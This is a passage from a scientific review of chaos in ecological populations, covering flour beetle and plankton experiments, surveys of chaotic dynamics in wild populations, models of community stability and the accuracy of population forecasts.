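In week 12 a single adult shares the bottle with 100 pupae, and about 70 of them survive to become adults. Two adults would have left about 50, and three about 35, so a difference of one beetle becomes a difference of about 20 within two weeks. When adults are numerous, differences shrink instead. The 15 adults in week 8 eat practically all of the 114 pupae, as 20 would have, so a difference of five beetles disappears. On average, small differences grow slowly. The Lyapunov exponent at this setting is 0.096 per two-week step, so a small error takes about 14 weeks to double.

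The strength of the cannibalism determines which behaviour appears. With w at zero and the same high adult death rate, the model nearly alternates between two states, because a large group of larvae eats the eggs that would have become the next large group. With w at 0.5 or more, one large cohort dominates and takes three steps to pass from larvae through pupae and adults to new larvae. The complicated behaviour occurs at values of w between these two cases.

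### Setting the rates by hand

Costantino, Cushing and colleagues first tested the model in *Experimentally induced transitions in the dynamic behaviour of insect populations*. They changed only the adult death rate, and the cultures went from steady numbers to regular cycles to irregular ones, as the model predicted. The team found no chaos, and the model had not predicted any at those death rates.

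For the second experiment, the team used the earlier parameter estimates to look for a route into chaos, and found one by holding d at 0.96 and raising w from 0 to 1. They set up 24 cultures in a dark incubator at 32 °C, each in a half-pint milk bottle with 20 grams of flour medium. They assigned three cultures to each of seven values of w and kept the other three as untouched controls. Every two weeks for 80 weeks, they counted all the beetles and moved them to fresh flour, then added or removed adults until the deaths and the number of new adults matched the chosen values of d and w. At every other count, they replaced the adults with adults from separate stock cultures to stop the beetles from evolving.

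The first report of chaos from this experiment relied on a single best estimate of the parameters. Perry, Woiwod and colleagues criticised the report in *Estimating chaos in an insect population* (1997). In 2001 Dennis and colleagues measured the uncertainty by refitting the model to 2,000 simulated copies of the experiment and recording the kind of behaviour each fit predicted.

| Pupal cannibalism, w | Behaviour of the fitted model without noise | Lyapunov exponent per step | Refits that were chaotic |
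|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (controls) | Steady level | −0.046 | None |
| 0 | Near-alternation between two states | 0.000 | None |
| 0.05 | Chaos | 0.029 | 39% |
| 0.10 | 26-step cycle | −0.109 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 8-step cycle | −0.076 | Under 1% |
| 0.35 | Chaos | 0.096 | 84% |
| 0.50 | 3-step cycle | −0.089 | None |
| 1.00 | 6-step cycle, close to a 3-step one | −0.003 | None |

The counts followed the broad predicted sequence well. The control counts stayed in a tight cluster, those from bottles with w at 0 formed two clusters, and those with w at 0.5 and 1 kept returning to the points of a three-step cycle. At values of w between 0 and 0.5, the counts scattered over a rough triangle, much as they did in simulations of the fitted model with noise.

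The finer classifications are less certain. An earlier analysis of the same cultures, which assumed a different kind of noise, found an 8-step cycle at w = 0.05 and chaos at w = 0.25, while the 2001 analysis found the reverse. The 80-week record could hardly settle the matter, since its 40 steps do not cover two rounds of a 26-step cycle. The two analyses agreed on chaos only at w = 0.35. Even there, about one refit in six gave a cycle instead, though always one of at least 19 steps, which cannot be distinguished from chaos in a record this short.

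### How well the beetle model forecast

The team also forecast each count from the one before. These forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in larvae and 98.5% of the variation in pupae, measured on the square roots of the counts. In the three bottles at w = 0.35, they accounted for 93%, 96% and over 99% of the variation in larvae.

That does not yet show forecast skill, because the team fitted the model to the same counts. This probably matters little, since the team used one set of four parameters for the larvae and pupae in all 24 bottles, and in two earlier studies had held back at least half the data to test predictions. The baseline is a greater weakness. The percentages compare the model with a forecast of the treatment average, which is a poor guess for numbers that swing from almost nothing to over a hundred. In the three-step treatments, repeating the count from six weeks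 earlier would also have done much better than the average.

The experiment mainly tested the model's larval equation. The experimenters imposed the adult equation by hand, so the data could not contradict it, and the pupal equation only sets larval survival at about 80%. The larval equation, with three parameters describing egg laying and egg cannibalism, predicted larval numbers well under very different treatments.

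Random variation was still large. If the model forecast 100 larvae, the actual count would fall between about 72 and 133 two times out of three. Dennis and colleagues attributed this to the chance births and deaths of individual beetles, partly because the errors for larvae and pupae were unrelated, whereas poor conditions in a given two weeks should reduce both. But independent births and deaths alone would produce errors only about a third as large, so something else must have varied too, perhaps the flour or the condition of the stock adults. Because errors this large occur every two weeks and old errors take 14 weeks to double, new chance events probably limit forecasts of the chaotic beetles more than chaos does.

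### Chaos with whole beetles

The model predicts 1.2 adults for week 10 of the table above, but a real bottle can only contain a whole number of adults. As Henson, Costantino and colleagues pointed out in *Lattice Effects Observed in Chaotic Dynamics of Experimental Populations*, a fixed rule for whole animals in bounded numbers must eventually cycle. The population has a limited number of possible states, so it must at some point return to one it has already visited and repeat itself from there.

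In *Explaining and predicting patterns in stochastic population systems* (2003), Henson, King and colleagues compared two versions of the model at w = 0.35. The usual version, which allows fractional numbers of beetles, was chaotic and kept returning to a rough 11-step pattern. The other version moved at each step to the most probable whole number of beetles and settled into a 6-step cycle. In 148 weeks of counts from one culture, they found stretches of both patterns. Random births and deaths kept moving the population between the two.

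They warned that such effects could hide chaos in ecological records, even for fairly large populations. An ecologist who saw only one of the 6-step stretches would reasonably report a regular cycle, and forecasts based on that cycle would work until the beetle population stopped following it.

### Six years of Baltic plankton

In March 1989 Reinhard Heerkloss, a biologist at the University of Rostock, started an experiment that was not tuned to produce chaos. He filled a plastic cylinder with 90 litres of water and a layer of sediment from the southern Baltic. He kept it at about 20 °C with constant aeration and a fixed daily cycle of light, and counted the organisms twice a week until October 1997. The tank held ten groups of organisms: three kinds of algae, three kinds of grazers, a predator that ate two of the grazers, bacteria, and two kinds of small crustaceans that fed on dead matter.

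Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, analysed 2,319 days of these counts, which gave 690 values for each group. Most of the species reproduce within days, so the record covers hundreds or thousands of generations. Numbers varied over several orders of magnitude even though conditions in the room stayed the same.

Benincà and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast each group from its own abundance and the levels of the groups and nutrients directly linked to it in the food web. For the smallest algae, these were nitrogen, phosphorus and the three kinds of grazers. A few days ahead, the forecasts explained 70% to 90% of the variation for most groups. By 15 to 30 days ahead, they explained much less. As the forecasts reached further ahead, the network soon did significantly better than the best linear model of the same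 data. This comparison is fairer than the one for the beetles, because a linear model can learn to forecast "same as last time" if that works.

Benincà and colleagues estimated Lyapunov exponents in two ways. The direct method, which measures how fast similar stretches of a record diverge, gave positive exponents for all nine series long enough to use, seven groups of organisms and two nutrients. The values lay between 0.051 and 0.066 per day, and Benincà and colleagues took the close agreement as a sign that every series reflected one chaotic attractor. However, the direct method also gives positive exponents for noise, and all nine series had been smoothed and rescaled in the same way. The estimate from the Jacobian method is stronger evidence. It used the slopes of the network fitted to the whole food web and gave 0.04 per day, with a lower confidence limit of 0.03.

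The nine exponents average 0.057, and at that rate a small error doubles in about 12 days. By the horizon formula, a horizon of 15 to 30 days then implies a starting error of roughly 20% to 40% of what the forecaster could tolerate. Halving that starting error would extend the horizon by about 12 days. The chaos is mild, and much of the difficulty comes from counting errors, the network's mistakes and any small disturbances that reached the tank.

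Benincà and colleagues argued that the species themselves caused the fluctuations, since conditions were constant and the correlations between groups matched the food web. Competing algae were negatively correlated, for example, as were some grazers and their food. The correlations were weak, none stronger than 0.30, so the constant conditions are better evidence. The researchers also found it "tempting" to suppose that other food webs lose predictability over a similar span of 5 to 15 generations. The experiment used only one tank, so it could not establish this or whether the same water would behave the same way twice.

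### Two bacteria and a predator

Microbes reproduce within hours, so an experimenter can repeat a run many times. In *Experimental demonstration of chaos in a microbial food web*, Becks, Hilker and colleagues grew two species of bacteria in chemostats with a single-celled predator that ate both. The predator preferred the better competitor, which let the weaker one survive. The experimenters varied the dilution rate, the share of the liquid that fresh medium replaces each day. Published models had predicted steady numbers at high rates, chaos at intermediate ones and regular cycles at low ones.

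| Volume replaced per day | What happened | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | The weaker competitor died out by day 6, and the other two species held steady | Negative |
| 75% | All three species held steady | Negative |
| 50% | Irregular fluctuations in all five runs | Positive |
| 45% | Regular cycles in both runs | Close to zero |

In one run, the experimenters raised the dilution rate from 50% to 75% after 30 days, and the irregular fluctuations gave way to steady numbers within about five days. This is strong evidence that the irregularity depended on the dilution rate and not on a fault in the apparatus.

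The exponents come from the direct method, which often mistakes noise for chaos. The steady and cycling runs act as a check, since the same method found no chaos in the same kind of counts from them. But the runs lasted 50 to 55 days at most, with about one sample a day, before contamination or a technical fault ended them, and a noisy cycle could look irregular over so few points. The run that changed rates also settled at different numbers from the one kept at 75% throughout, and Becks and colleagues suggested that the populations might have evolved in the meantime. Thirty days is about 240 generations for these microbes.

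### Why possible does not mean common

Together, these experiments show that chaos can occur in living populations as well as in equations. The beetle experiments are the best evidence for the mechanism, because the team had a biological model, chose the settings in advance and ran replicates. The plankton tank is the best evidence that a community of many species can be chaotic without experimenters setting the conditions to produce chaos.

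These experiments don't show how common chaos is, because the experimenters mostly went looking for it, and the number of chaotic treatments mainly reflects which treatments they chose to run. The untouched beetle populations were steady. To make the others chaotic, the team had to kill 96% of the adults every two weeks, compared with fewer than 1% in the controls, and raise pupal cannibalism to about 75 times its natural rate. The microbes fluctuated irregularly when half of the medium was replaced each day but cycled regularly when 45% was replaced.

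Laboratory conditions could make chaos either easier or harder to find than in nature. Replacing the flour every two weeks keeps the beetles in time with the census and the model's time step, which makes chaos easier to detect than in wild insects that breed at different times. Movement between habitat patches can suppress chaos, while seasons and weather can promote it, and the laboratory removes all three.

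Size and lifespan also limit laboratory experiments. All of these organisms breed within hours, days or weeks, whereas an 80-week experiment on voles or lynx would cover only a few generations at best. For such animals, ecologists have to rely on noisy field records from many populations that were not chosen for their irregularity.

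## How common chaos is in wild populations

Published estimates of the share of wild populations that are chaotic range from one in 634 to more than one in three. The estimates differ partly because ecologists studied different organisms, and partly because their models let the next count depend on different numbers of past counts.

### From one population in 36 to three in 27

The 1976 insect survey assumed that next year's numbers depend only on this year's. Turchin and Taylor (1992), in *Complex dynamics in ecological time series*, let them depend on last year's as well, because natural enemies often act with a delay. For example, many caterpillars this year can lead to many parasitic wasps next year and few caterpillars the year after. For each population, Turchin and Taylor fitted a curved surface relating the yearly change in numbers to the two most recent counts, then worked out how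 a population following the fitted relationship would behave.

Of the 14 insect populations, three returned directly to a stable level and six did so through shrinking oscillations. One followed a repeating cycle. Two were quasiperiodic, combining rhythms whose lengths have no common multiple, so the pattern never exactly repeats, although small initial differences do not grow. One showed no sign of regulation, and one, the beech aphid, was chaotic. The 22 vertebrate populations showed a similar range of behavior, but none was chaotic.

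That makes one chaotic population in 36, and none after the later reanalysis of the aphid. But ten of the 14 insects had rules that produce oscillations, and Turchin and Taylor concluded that the whole range from strong stability to chaos probably exists in nature. They also checked how strongly counts a given number of years apart were correlated, and the results agreed with the oscillations. This check can't show whether the aphid population was chaotic, because chaos and noise can look the same by that measure.

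In their 1995 survey, Ellner and Turchin used more flexible models and calculated Lyapunov exponents from the fitted slopes. Excluding four series of measles cases, they found chaos in three of 27 field series (11%), which they thought was probably an underestimate. With so few series, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. Many of their exponents were also close to zero, so a small error in the estimate could change whether a population was classed as chaotic.

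### A field case: northern voles

In northern Fennoscandia, vole numbers rise and crash every few years, while farther south in Europe they are fairly steady. Turchin found that 15 of 23 northern series were chaotic, as the 1993 review reported, and this made these voles the best candidates for chaos in the wild.

Falck and colleagues (1995), in *Bootstrap estimated uncertainty of the dominant Lyapunov exponent for Holarctic microtine rodents*, estimated the uncertainty of such exponents by bootstrapping, which means repeating an estimate on many artificial records derived from the original one. They found no general evidence of chaos north of 60° latitude, although northern and southern populations seemed to behave differently. Turchin criticised the method and introduced new data from 17 sites, pooling all species of voles and lemmings at each. In their reply, *Voles and lemmings* (1995),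 Falck and colleagues analysed the new data both pooled and species by species, and reached the same conclusion.

Turchin then looked for a biological cause. Weasels in the north eat little except voles, so their numbers rise only after voles become common, and they go on killing voles after the decline begins. This delay can drive a cycle. Generalist predators, which are more important in the south, eat voles when voles are plentiful and switch to other prey when voles are scarce, which damps the fluctuations. In *An Empirically Based Model for Latitudinal Gradient in Vole Population Dynamics*, Turchin and Hanski (1996) included both kinds of predator in a model and estimated its parameters. The model accurately predicted how the size and length of the fluctuations change with latitude. It also predicted a shift from stability to chaos towards the north.

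The successful predictions are good evidence that predators cause the pattern, but weaker evidence of chaos, because a regular cycle with noise could have the same size and length. In *Nonlinear time‐series modeling of vole population fluctuations*, Turchin found a similar contrast in the records themselves. Northern populations had positive estimated exponents and were highly predictable one year ahead, while southern populations had negative estimated exponents and were not predictable even one year ahead.

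Turchin and Ellner (2000), in *Living on the Edge of Chaos*, combined the two approaches. They chose the parameters of a mechanistic model to give the best short-term forecasts of the vole records, a method that doesn't require predator counts. In the best-fitting model, the long-run Lyapunov exponent was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the median local exponent was clearly positive. Small differences between two vole populations therefore grow during some parts of the cycle and shrink during others.

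This result supports Falck and colleagues on the long-run exponent, because years of work had still not shown it to be positive for the northern voles. Turchin and Ellner acknowledged that no field population was yet widely accepted as an example of chaos. Their local exponents are more useful to a forecaster than a verdict on whether the population as a whole is chaotic, because they imply that forecasts will be much less certain in some phases of the cycle than in others.

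### One series in 634

The lowest estimate comes from a 2007 analysis of mammals, birds, fish and insects, which found one chaotic series among 634, according to Rogers and colleagues. Like the 1976 survey, it fitted an equation of fixed form in which the next count depends only on the latest one.

An invented example shows how much such an equation can miss. Suppose an insect takes two years to mature, so the even-year and odd-year broods never meet. Each brood follows the logistic map with r = 4, so both are chaotic. Plotting each year's count against the previous year's gives a shapeless scatter, because the two counts come from unrelated broods. The best curve through the scatter is a flat line, and its slope of zero implies an extremely stable population. Plotting each count against the one two years earlier gives the parabola of the logistic map.

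Few real populations would have a rule so hard to detect. Still, the figure of one in 634, like the result of the 1976 survey, is evidence only against chaos caused by crowding within a single species.

### The 2022 count

By the 2000s many ecologists thought the question was settled. According to Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought* (2022), when Stephan Munch, an ecologist in Santa Cruz, suggested to colleagues that chaos must be common, one replied, "Didn't we disprove that in the '90s?" In *Chaos in ecology is more common than you think*, his co-author Tanya Rogers recalled being shocked that nobody had repeated the 1995 analysis with newer data.

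Rogers, Munch and Bethany Johnson took their data from the Global Population Dynamics Database, which was begun in 1994 and holds 4,471 series. They kept only field surveys with at least 30 counts, few gaps, not too many zeros and a reasonable quality rating, and excluded harvest records and human diseases. This left 172 series, 109 of them annual, covering 138 kinds of organism from 57 places. The longest had 197 counts.

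The Jacobian method, the most reliable of those tested, classified 58 series (34%) as chaotic. Recurrence quantification classified 71 as chaotic and permutation entropy 87, but both produced more false alarms in the simulations. The share of chaotic series varied greatly between groups.

| Group | Series | Chaotic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phytoplankton | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| Zooplankton | 13 | 10 | 77% |
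| Insects | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| Bony fishes | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Birds | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Mammals | 38 | 6 | 16% |

Munch told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the difference between groups "really wasn't in the literature at all". Plankton made up a fifth of the series and almost half of the chaotic ones. The Jacobian method misses some 29% of chaotic series, so 27 chaotic results among 34 plankton series is about what one would expect if all 34 were chaotic. Without plankton, the chaotic share falls to 31 of 138, or 22%. That is still twice the 1995 figure, but the 1995 survey had no plankton and too few series to rule out a share of 22%. Much of the apparent rise since 1995 may therefore come from the choice of organisms.

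To find out why most earlier counts had been so low, Rogers and colleagues repeated their analysis with the embedding dimension fixed at one, so that predictions could use only the latest value. The share of series classified as chaotic fell from 34% to 9.9%, with declines in every group. When they also imposed the fixed equations used in the earlier surveys, the share fell to 6% or less.

| Year of count | Series | Past counts allowed | Form of the rule | Chaotic |
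|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 28 | 1 | Fixed | 4% |
| 1992 | 36 | 2 | Flexible | 3% |
| 1995 | 27 | Several | Flexible | 11% |
| 2007 | 634 | 1 | Fixed | 0.2% |
| 2022 | 172 | Up to 6 | Flexible | 34% |
| 2022, restricted | 172 | 1 | Flexible | 10% |
| 2022, restricted further | 172 | 1 | Fixed | 6% or less |

The last three rows use the same data, so organisms and record lengths cannot explain the differences between them. The extra past values could have led to false detections of chaos by fitting noise, but the false-alarm rate in the simulations was low, so this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

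Longer series were also classified as chaotic more often, at 42% of the 106 series with at least 50 counts and 58% of the 57 with at least 70. Many of the longest series were plankton, which partly explains the rise. But 30 of the 57 were not plankton and had fewer than four generations between counts, and 40% of those were classified as chaotic, compared with 22% of all non-plankton series. When Rogers and colleagues cut the 58 chaotic series down to their last 30 counts, 24 were no longer classified as chaotic.

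Failing to find chaos in a short record is weak evidence that a population is stable. Widely spaced counts can also hide chaos, because a chaotic population looks random when several Lyapunov times pass between counts.

### Many series from one place

The 172 series are not all independent evidence. Of the 34 plankton series, 33 came from a single location, as did 15 of the 17 fish series. If all the species at a place affect one another strongly and on similar time scales, they form one system with one largest Lyapunov exponent, and each series gives another estimate of that exponent. The nine exponents from the Baltic plankton tank are similar, which is consistent with this.

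Rogers and colleagues replied that real ecosystems often consist of loosely connected parts, each with its own exponent. The number of independent exponents at a place is then between one and the number of species, but they could not determine it from their data. Only three places had more than eight series. At two of these, the exponents seemed to fall into two groups, which is weak evidence of separate parts.

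A conservative test treated each place as one system and classified it as chaotic if more than half of its series were. By that rule, 12 of the 57 places (21%) were chaotic.

| Group | Places | Chaotic places |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 12 | 5 |
| Birds | 16 | 4 |
| Mammals | 22 | 2 |

Too few places had plankton or fish to calculate a share for either. A second calculation used the error rates from the simulations to estimate the probability that each place was chaotic. That probability exceeded 50% at a quarter of the places and 80% at 19%.

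The 21% figure is a better guide than 34% to how widespread chaos is, at least for the kinds of animals in the database. It is based on only 57 places, so sampling error leaves a range of about 12% to 33%. The high shares for plankton come almost entirely from one site.

Rogers and colleagues suggested that the share of chaotic populations could be much higher than a third, because birds and mammals make up 58% of their series but less than 1% of the world's species. Leaving out birds and mammals raises the chaotic share to 41 of 72 series, or 57%. But 48 of those 72 series come from at most two places, so extrapolating to millions of unstudied species is mostly guesswork.

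### Drifting water, trends and noise

Marine plankton live in patches, and currents carry the patches past a fixed sampling station. The counts then rise and fall irregularly even if the number of organisms in the wider sea is steady. Moving water can itself be chaotic, so a test could detect real chaos that has nothing to do with births, deaths or predation.

Rogers and colleagues pointed out that the marine counts had seasonal peaks and troughs lasting for months, whereas passing patches should cause briefer changes. They also analysed 34 monthly series of zooplankton counts from three lakes (Lake Zurich, Lake Geneva, and Oneida Lake in New York State), where less water flows in and out. These series had between 138 and 639 counts each, and 47% were chaotic.

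The lake result makes it unlikely that drift explains all the plankton chaos, but drift may still explain some of it. The rate of chaos in the lakes, 47%, was well below the 77% for zooplankton in the main data set, even though the lake records were longer and chaos should have been easier to detect in them.

A trend can also make a population look chaotic when it isn't. If two flocks of geese differ by a few birds and both grow by 10% a year, the difference between them also grows by 10% a year, so the exponent is positive (ln 1.1, or about 0.095). The flocks are not chaotic, because chaos is bounded and this growth is not. Among the series they had classified as chaotic, Rogers and colleagues found six with a strong trend or nearly linear dynamics (four of birds, one of a mammal and one of an insect). Reclassifying these as not chaotic lowers the chaotic share from 34% to 30% overall and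 from 18% to 11% for birds. They acknowledged that their checks would miss subtler changes, such as a gradual shift in a population's growth rate. They also noted that an exponent from a short record describes the population's behavior in those years and may not hold in the long run.

If noise were causing false positives, the chaotic label should be more common among series that the fitted models predicted badly. Rogers and colleagues found no such relation. The share of series classified as chaotic was still 34% when they kept only those in which the forecasts explained more than a quarter of the variance, and chaotic series were on average slightly more predictable than the others.

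Flagg, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Stochastic Fluctuations from Deterministic Population Dynamics*, tested the effect of noise more directly by adding random shocks, proportional to population size, to the logistic map and the flour beetle model. They averaged the Lyapunov exponent over 100 runs at each noise level. In the logistic map, non-chaotic settings gave a positive exponent, the usual sign of chaos, once the noise was strong enough. In the beetle model, a steady population kept a negative exponent at every noise level, while a chaotic one eventually appeared stable as the noise increased.

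So noise can cause errors in both directions, but it is only a modest threat to the 2022 count. The false chaos required heavy noise, and the 2022 share was just as high among the better-predicted series, where heavy noise is less likely. Some of the positive exponents may also be genuine by the 1993 definition, under which noise can make a stable population amplify small differences. Flagg and colleagues sensibly proposed that ecologists publish with each exponent an estimate of how much forecast error comes from uncertainty about the starting state and how much from noise.

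### Body size

Rogers and colleagues expressed the exponents of the chaotic populations per month and found that small organisms had larger exponents than big ones. They combined their results with published exponents, including some from laboratory experiments, and found that the exponent was proportional to body mass raised to the power −0.15, with a standard error of 0.013. An organism a thousand times heavier has an exponent about a third as large, so by the horizon formula its population is predictable for about three times as many months. For an organism a million times heavier, the horizon is eight times as long.

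One plausible reason that chaos is detected less often in long-lived species is that they have lower death rates and so affect one another more slowly. They may also be less sensitive to changes in the weather. Another possible reason is that a 40-year record covers hundreds of generations of plankton but few of a large mammal, which leaves less opportunity to detect chaos. Rogers and colleagues tested this by shortening the records and checking whether long-lived species stopped being classified as chaotic more often than short-lived ones. They did, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only 49 series the test could easily have missed a real effect.

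Converting the exponents to months is another reason for caution, because ecologists usually count birds and mammals once a year and plankton every month. If every chaotic series had the same exponent per count, dividing the annual ones by 12 would make large animals look less chaotic per month. The fitted relation predicts a 12-fold difference only between organisms whose masses differ 16-millionfold. But the exponents from the laboratory and the lakes follow the same relation, and Rogers and colleagues considered that agreement hard to reconcile with a statistical artefact. The relation seems more reliable for comparing organisms of very different sizes than for comparing, say, a vole with a hare.

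### Whole communities near the edge of instability

Counting chaotic populations one series at a time leaves open why chaos should occur in a community at all. One answer comes from an argument that May published in 1972, before his work on the logistic map. Suppose that each of S species, left alone, would return to its usual abundance at a rate of 1. Each species is also affected by a random fraction C of the others, and the effects are random in sign, with a typical size of s. The community recovers from small disturbances only if

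g = s·√(S·C) < 1

The square root appears because the effects of S·C neighbours are random in sign and partly cancel. With C = 0.1, s must be below 0.32 for a community of 100 species to be stable, and below 0.1 for a community of 1,000. Diverse communities with strong interactions should therefore be unstable, unless their interactions are far from random.

Calvo, Roig and colleagues (2026), in *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability*, simulated communities of 1,000 species beyond this limit. The Lyapunov exponent was negative below g = 1. Chaos occurred in a narrow band just above that value, and with still stronger interactions the populations grew without bound, which no real community can do. Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte (2024), in *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species*, found that chaos is the usual outcome in a similar model if interactions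 are strong and a few immigrants keep species from dying out. Each species is rare for long periods and abundant for shorter ones, while the overall mixture of rare and common species stays the same. That mixture resembles the one in marine plankton, although models without chaos can also produce realistic mixtures.

Other models produce chaos with fewer species. *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* describes chaos caused by temperature changes, and *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* reports chaos in the laboratory with just two types of the bacterium *E. coli* and an intermittent food supply.

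Calvo and colleagues also estimated g for real communities of microbes. Near the limit, disturbances pass from species to species and fade slowly, so pairs of species vary together, or in opposition, more strongly. The spread of these pairwise covariances therefore gives an estimate of g. By this estimate, microbial communities from the environment and from human guts were both near the limit. Gut communities from people with conditions such as Crohn's disease or colorectal cancer were further from it, on the stable side, than those from healthy people.

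The ranking of healthy and diseased guts may be useful for diagnosis whatever its cause. Interpreting it as a distance from instability assumes that random changes in the environment affect each species independently. If a change of diet favours fifty species at once, they will vary together without interacting, and the method will place the community closer to instability than it is. Calvo and colleagues acknowledged that shared responses could have this effect, but earlier work by some of them had suggested that differences in interactions matter more. Even a community just inside the limit is stable rather than chaotic.

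Megías, Ontiveros and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent determination of stability regimes in natural ecological communities*, used records of abundance over time, including those of tropical forests and plankton, to estimate the average interaction between species, its variability and the strength of environmental noise, without measuring each pair of species. Their model has two realistic regimes. If the standard deviation of a typical species' abundance is smaller than its mean, the community is in stable coexistence. If it is larger, species spend most of their time close to extinction. For example, a typical species with a mean of 100 indicates stable coexistence if its standard deviation is 60, but not if it is 150. Natural communities fell on both sides of this boundary, so the data do not support a general rule that communities sit at the boundary.

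This boundary also differs from the one between stability and chaos. Megías and colleagues modeled interactions as changing at random from moment to moment, so they attributed irregularity to noise from the start. A chaotic population can easily fall on their stable side. For example, the logistic map with r = 4, which is chaotic, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35.

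## How well wild populations are forecast

Methods that learn from past patterns should predict the next one or two counts of a chaotic population better than simple rules do. If chaos is as common as the 2022 estimate suggests, this advantage should appear in real records. Ecologists can check by hiding the last few years of a record, forecasting them from the earlier years, and comparing the errors with those of a baseline forecast.

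### Two thousand records against "same as last time"

Ward, Holmes and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity is costly*, ran this test on 2,379 records of vertebrates, each with at least 25 consecutive observations. Most were counts or indices of birds, mammals and spawning salmon. For marine fish they used productivity, the number of young fish per unit weight of spawning adults, because the adult figures in their database were smoothed output from fisheries models. Forecasts of those figures would partly have predicted the output of those models.

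The study compared 49 models in three groups. The first group was linear models. The simplest of these forecasts no change from the last count, while others let the next value depend on several recent values or recent forecast errors. The second group fitted straight lines or smooth curves to counts over time. The third group learned the pattern from past values without a fixed equation, and included simplex projection, the S-map and neural networks.

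Ward and colleagues fitted each model to all but the last five years of a record, then forecast those five years. They scored each forecast by

scaled error = |forecast − actual| / average |change from one year to the next|

where the average change comes from the years used for fitting. If a population usually changes by 20% a year and the forecast is wrong by 10%, the score is about 0.5. One year ahead, "same as last time" scores about 1, or slightly more in a short record.

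| Group | Records | Best models compared with "same as last time" |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1,322 | About equal |
| Mammals | 46 | About equal |
| Marine fish productivity | 214 | About equal |
| Salmon | 289 | Simple linear models did better |

For the groups other than salmon, the best models only matched the baseline or did slightly better, and their errors grew with each extra year forecast. Simplex projection did poorly for all three groups. The S-map, neural networks and linear trends over time were among the worst.

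The failure came even though, in every group, a rise in one year tended to precede a fall in the next, a pattern that a model can in principle use. A forecaster has to estimate the strength of any pattern, and an estimate from 20 years of data is rough. A steady trend is the simplest case. Suppose that numbers change at random each year with a standard deviation of s, and that the forecaster estimates a trend from n yearly changes. The estimated trend is wrong by about s/√n per year. After h years, this adds h²s²/n to the mean squared error of h·s² from the random changes. If there is no true trend, estimating one from 20 yearly changes makes the mean squared error five years ahead 25% larger. Estimating the trend improves the forecast only if the true trend is larger than s/√20, or 22% of a typical year's change. A bird population that varies by 20% a year would have to be growing or shrinking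 by more than about 4.5% a year for the estimate to help.

Simplex projection and the S-map have more to estimate than a trend model does, and they were fitted to only one short record at a time. In simulations by Hsieh and colleagues, the S-map lost its clear advantage with records that short. In *The cost of complexity in forecasts of population abundances*, Chevalier and Knape (2020) used information from other sites to help fit the model for each site. This reduced the penalty for complex models but did not remove it.

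Ward and colleagues found smaller scaled errors for larger, longer-lived marine fish and for birds higher in the food chain. For these species, smooth curves and simple linear models could improve on a forecast that repeated the last observed value. For small, fast-growing fish such as sardines and anchovies, none of the methods tested did. This pattern agrees with the finding that large organisms have smaller Lyapunov exponents, but it would also be expected if populations of large, long-lived animals simply changed slowly.

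### Salmon, and what the test leaves open for fisheries

Salmon were the exception because several species have regular cycles. Pink and sockeye salmon return in cycles with an even number of years, so the count from two years ago can be a better guide than last year's. For some salmon, forecasts two and four years ahead were as accurate as forecasts one year ahead. Simplex projection and random forests, which average many decision trees, matched the simple linear models for pink and sockeye salmon, but did worse than repeating the last count for the less cyclic species.

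Even where the past clearly repeated itself, pattern matching did only as well as a linear model. The test left out the models fisheries managers normally use, such as Ricker's equation, which predicts the number of young fish from the number of spawners. It therefore can't show whether managers who use such an equation would gain from simplex projection. None of the 49 models used anything except the series itself, though managers often also have catch records, ocean temperatures and the ages of the fish.

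The results count against strong chaos in most of these populations. "Same as last time" is a poor forecast for a strongly chaotic system. Successive values of the tent map are uncorrelated, so repeating the last value gives twice the mean squared error of always forecasting the average. A forecaster who knows the map's rule explains 88% of the variance even with shocks of 0.1. If most of the birds had behaved like this, flexible methods should have won easily, even with 20 counts. But the scores are averages over each group, so they could hide a minority of chaotic populations. Most of the records were also of birds, in which the 2022 count found relatively little chaos.

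### Measuring how far ahead a forecast lasts

Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, proposed summarising a forecast by the time at which its accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold could be the accuracy of a simple model, as in this report's definition of the forecast horizon, or the accuracy a manager needs.

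The choice of threshold matters more for some systems than others. Two of the systems compared earlier, the tent map with shocks of 0.01 and the slowly fading series with a² = 0.88, can both be forecast about four steps ahead if a useful forecast must explain 60% of the variance. If 30% is enough, the horizon is five steps for the tent map and nine for the fading series. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and horizons from studies with different thresholds can't be compared.

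To show what shortens a forecast horizon, Petchey and colleagues ran the Ricker-Moran equation in its chaotic range, treating one run as the true population and others as forecasts of it. The correlation between the two started close to 1 and fell to nearly zero within 30 generations. More accurate starting counts lengthened the horizon only when the growth rate was well known. Chance births and deaths in the true population shortened the horizon sharply, however well the forecaster knew the growth rate and starting count.

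In a second model, several species competed for the same resources. When the species could evolve but the forecaster's model ignored evolution, total biomass could be forecast further ahead than the abundance of a single species. One likely reason is that other species take up the resources that a declining species leaves. Without evolution, the two could be forecast about equally far ahead.

They also measured horizons for the Baltic plankton tank, using the published neural network forecasts and a threshold of 60% of the variance. The smallest organisms all had short horizons, while those of larger organisms ranged from short to long. Groups that ate, or were eaten by, many others tended to have shorter horizons. With so few groups in one tank, neither pattern was statistically significant (smallest p-value 0.055), so the results only weakly support the idea that larger organisms are predictable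 for longer.

### Can a record show in advance how predictable it is?

A forecast may be poor because the model is poor or because the population is inherently unpredictable. In *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series*, Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues (2019) tried to distinguish these causes using a version of permutation entropy that gives more weight to large swings. Permutation entropy is low for a regular series and close to 1 for a random one. A better model would probably improve forecasts of a series with low entropy and a large forecast error, but forecasts of a series with high entropy may already be about as accurate as they can be.

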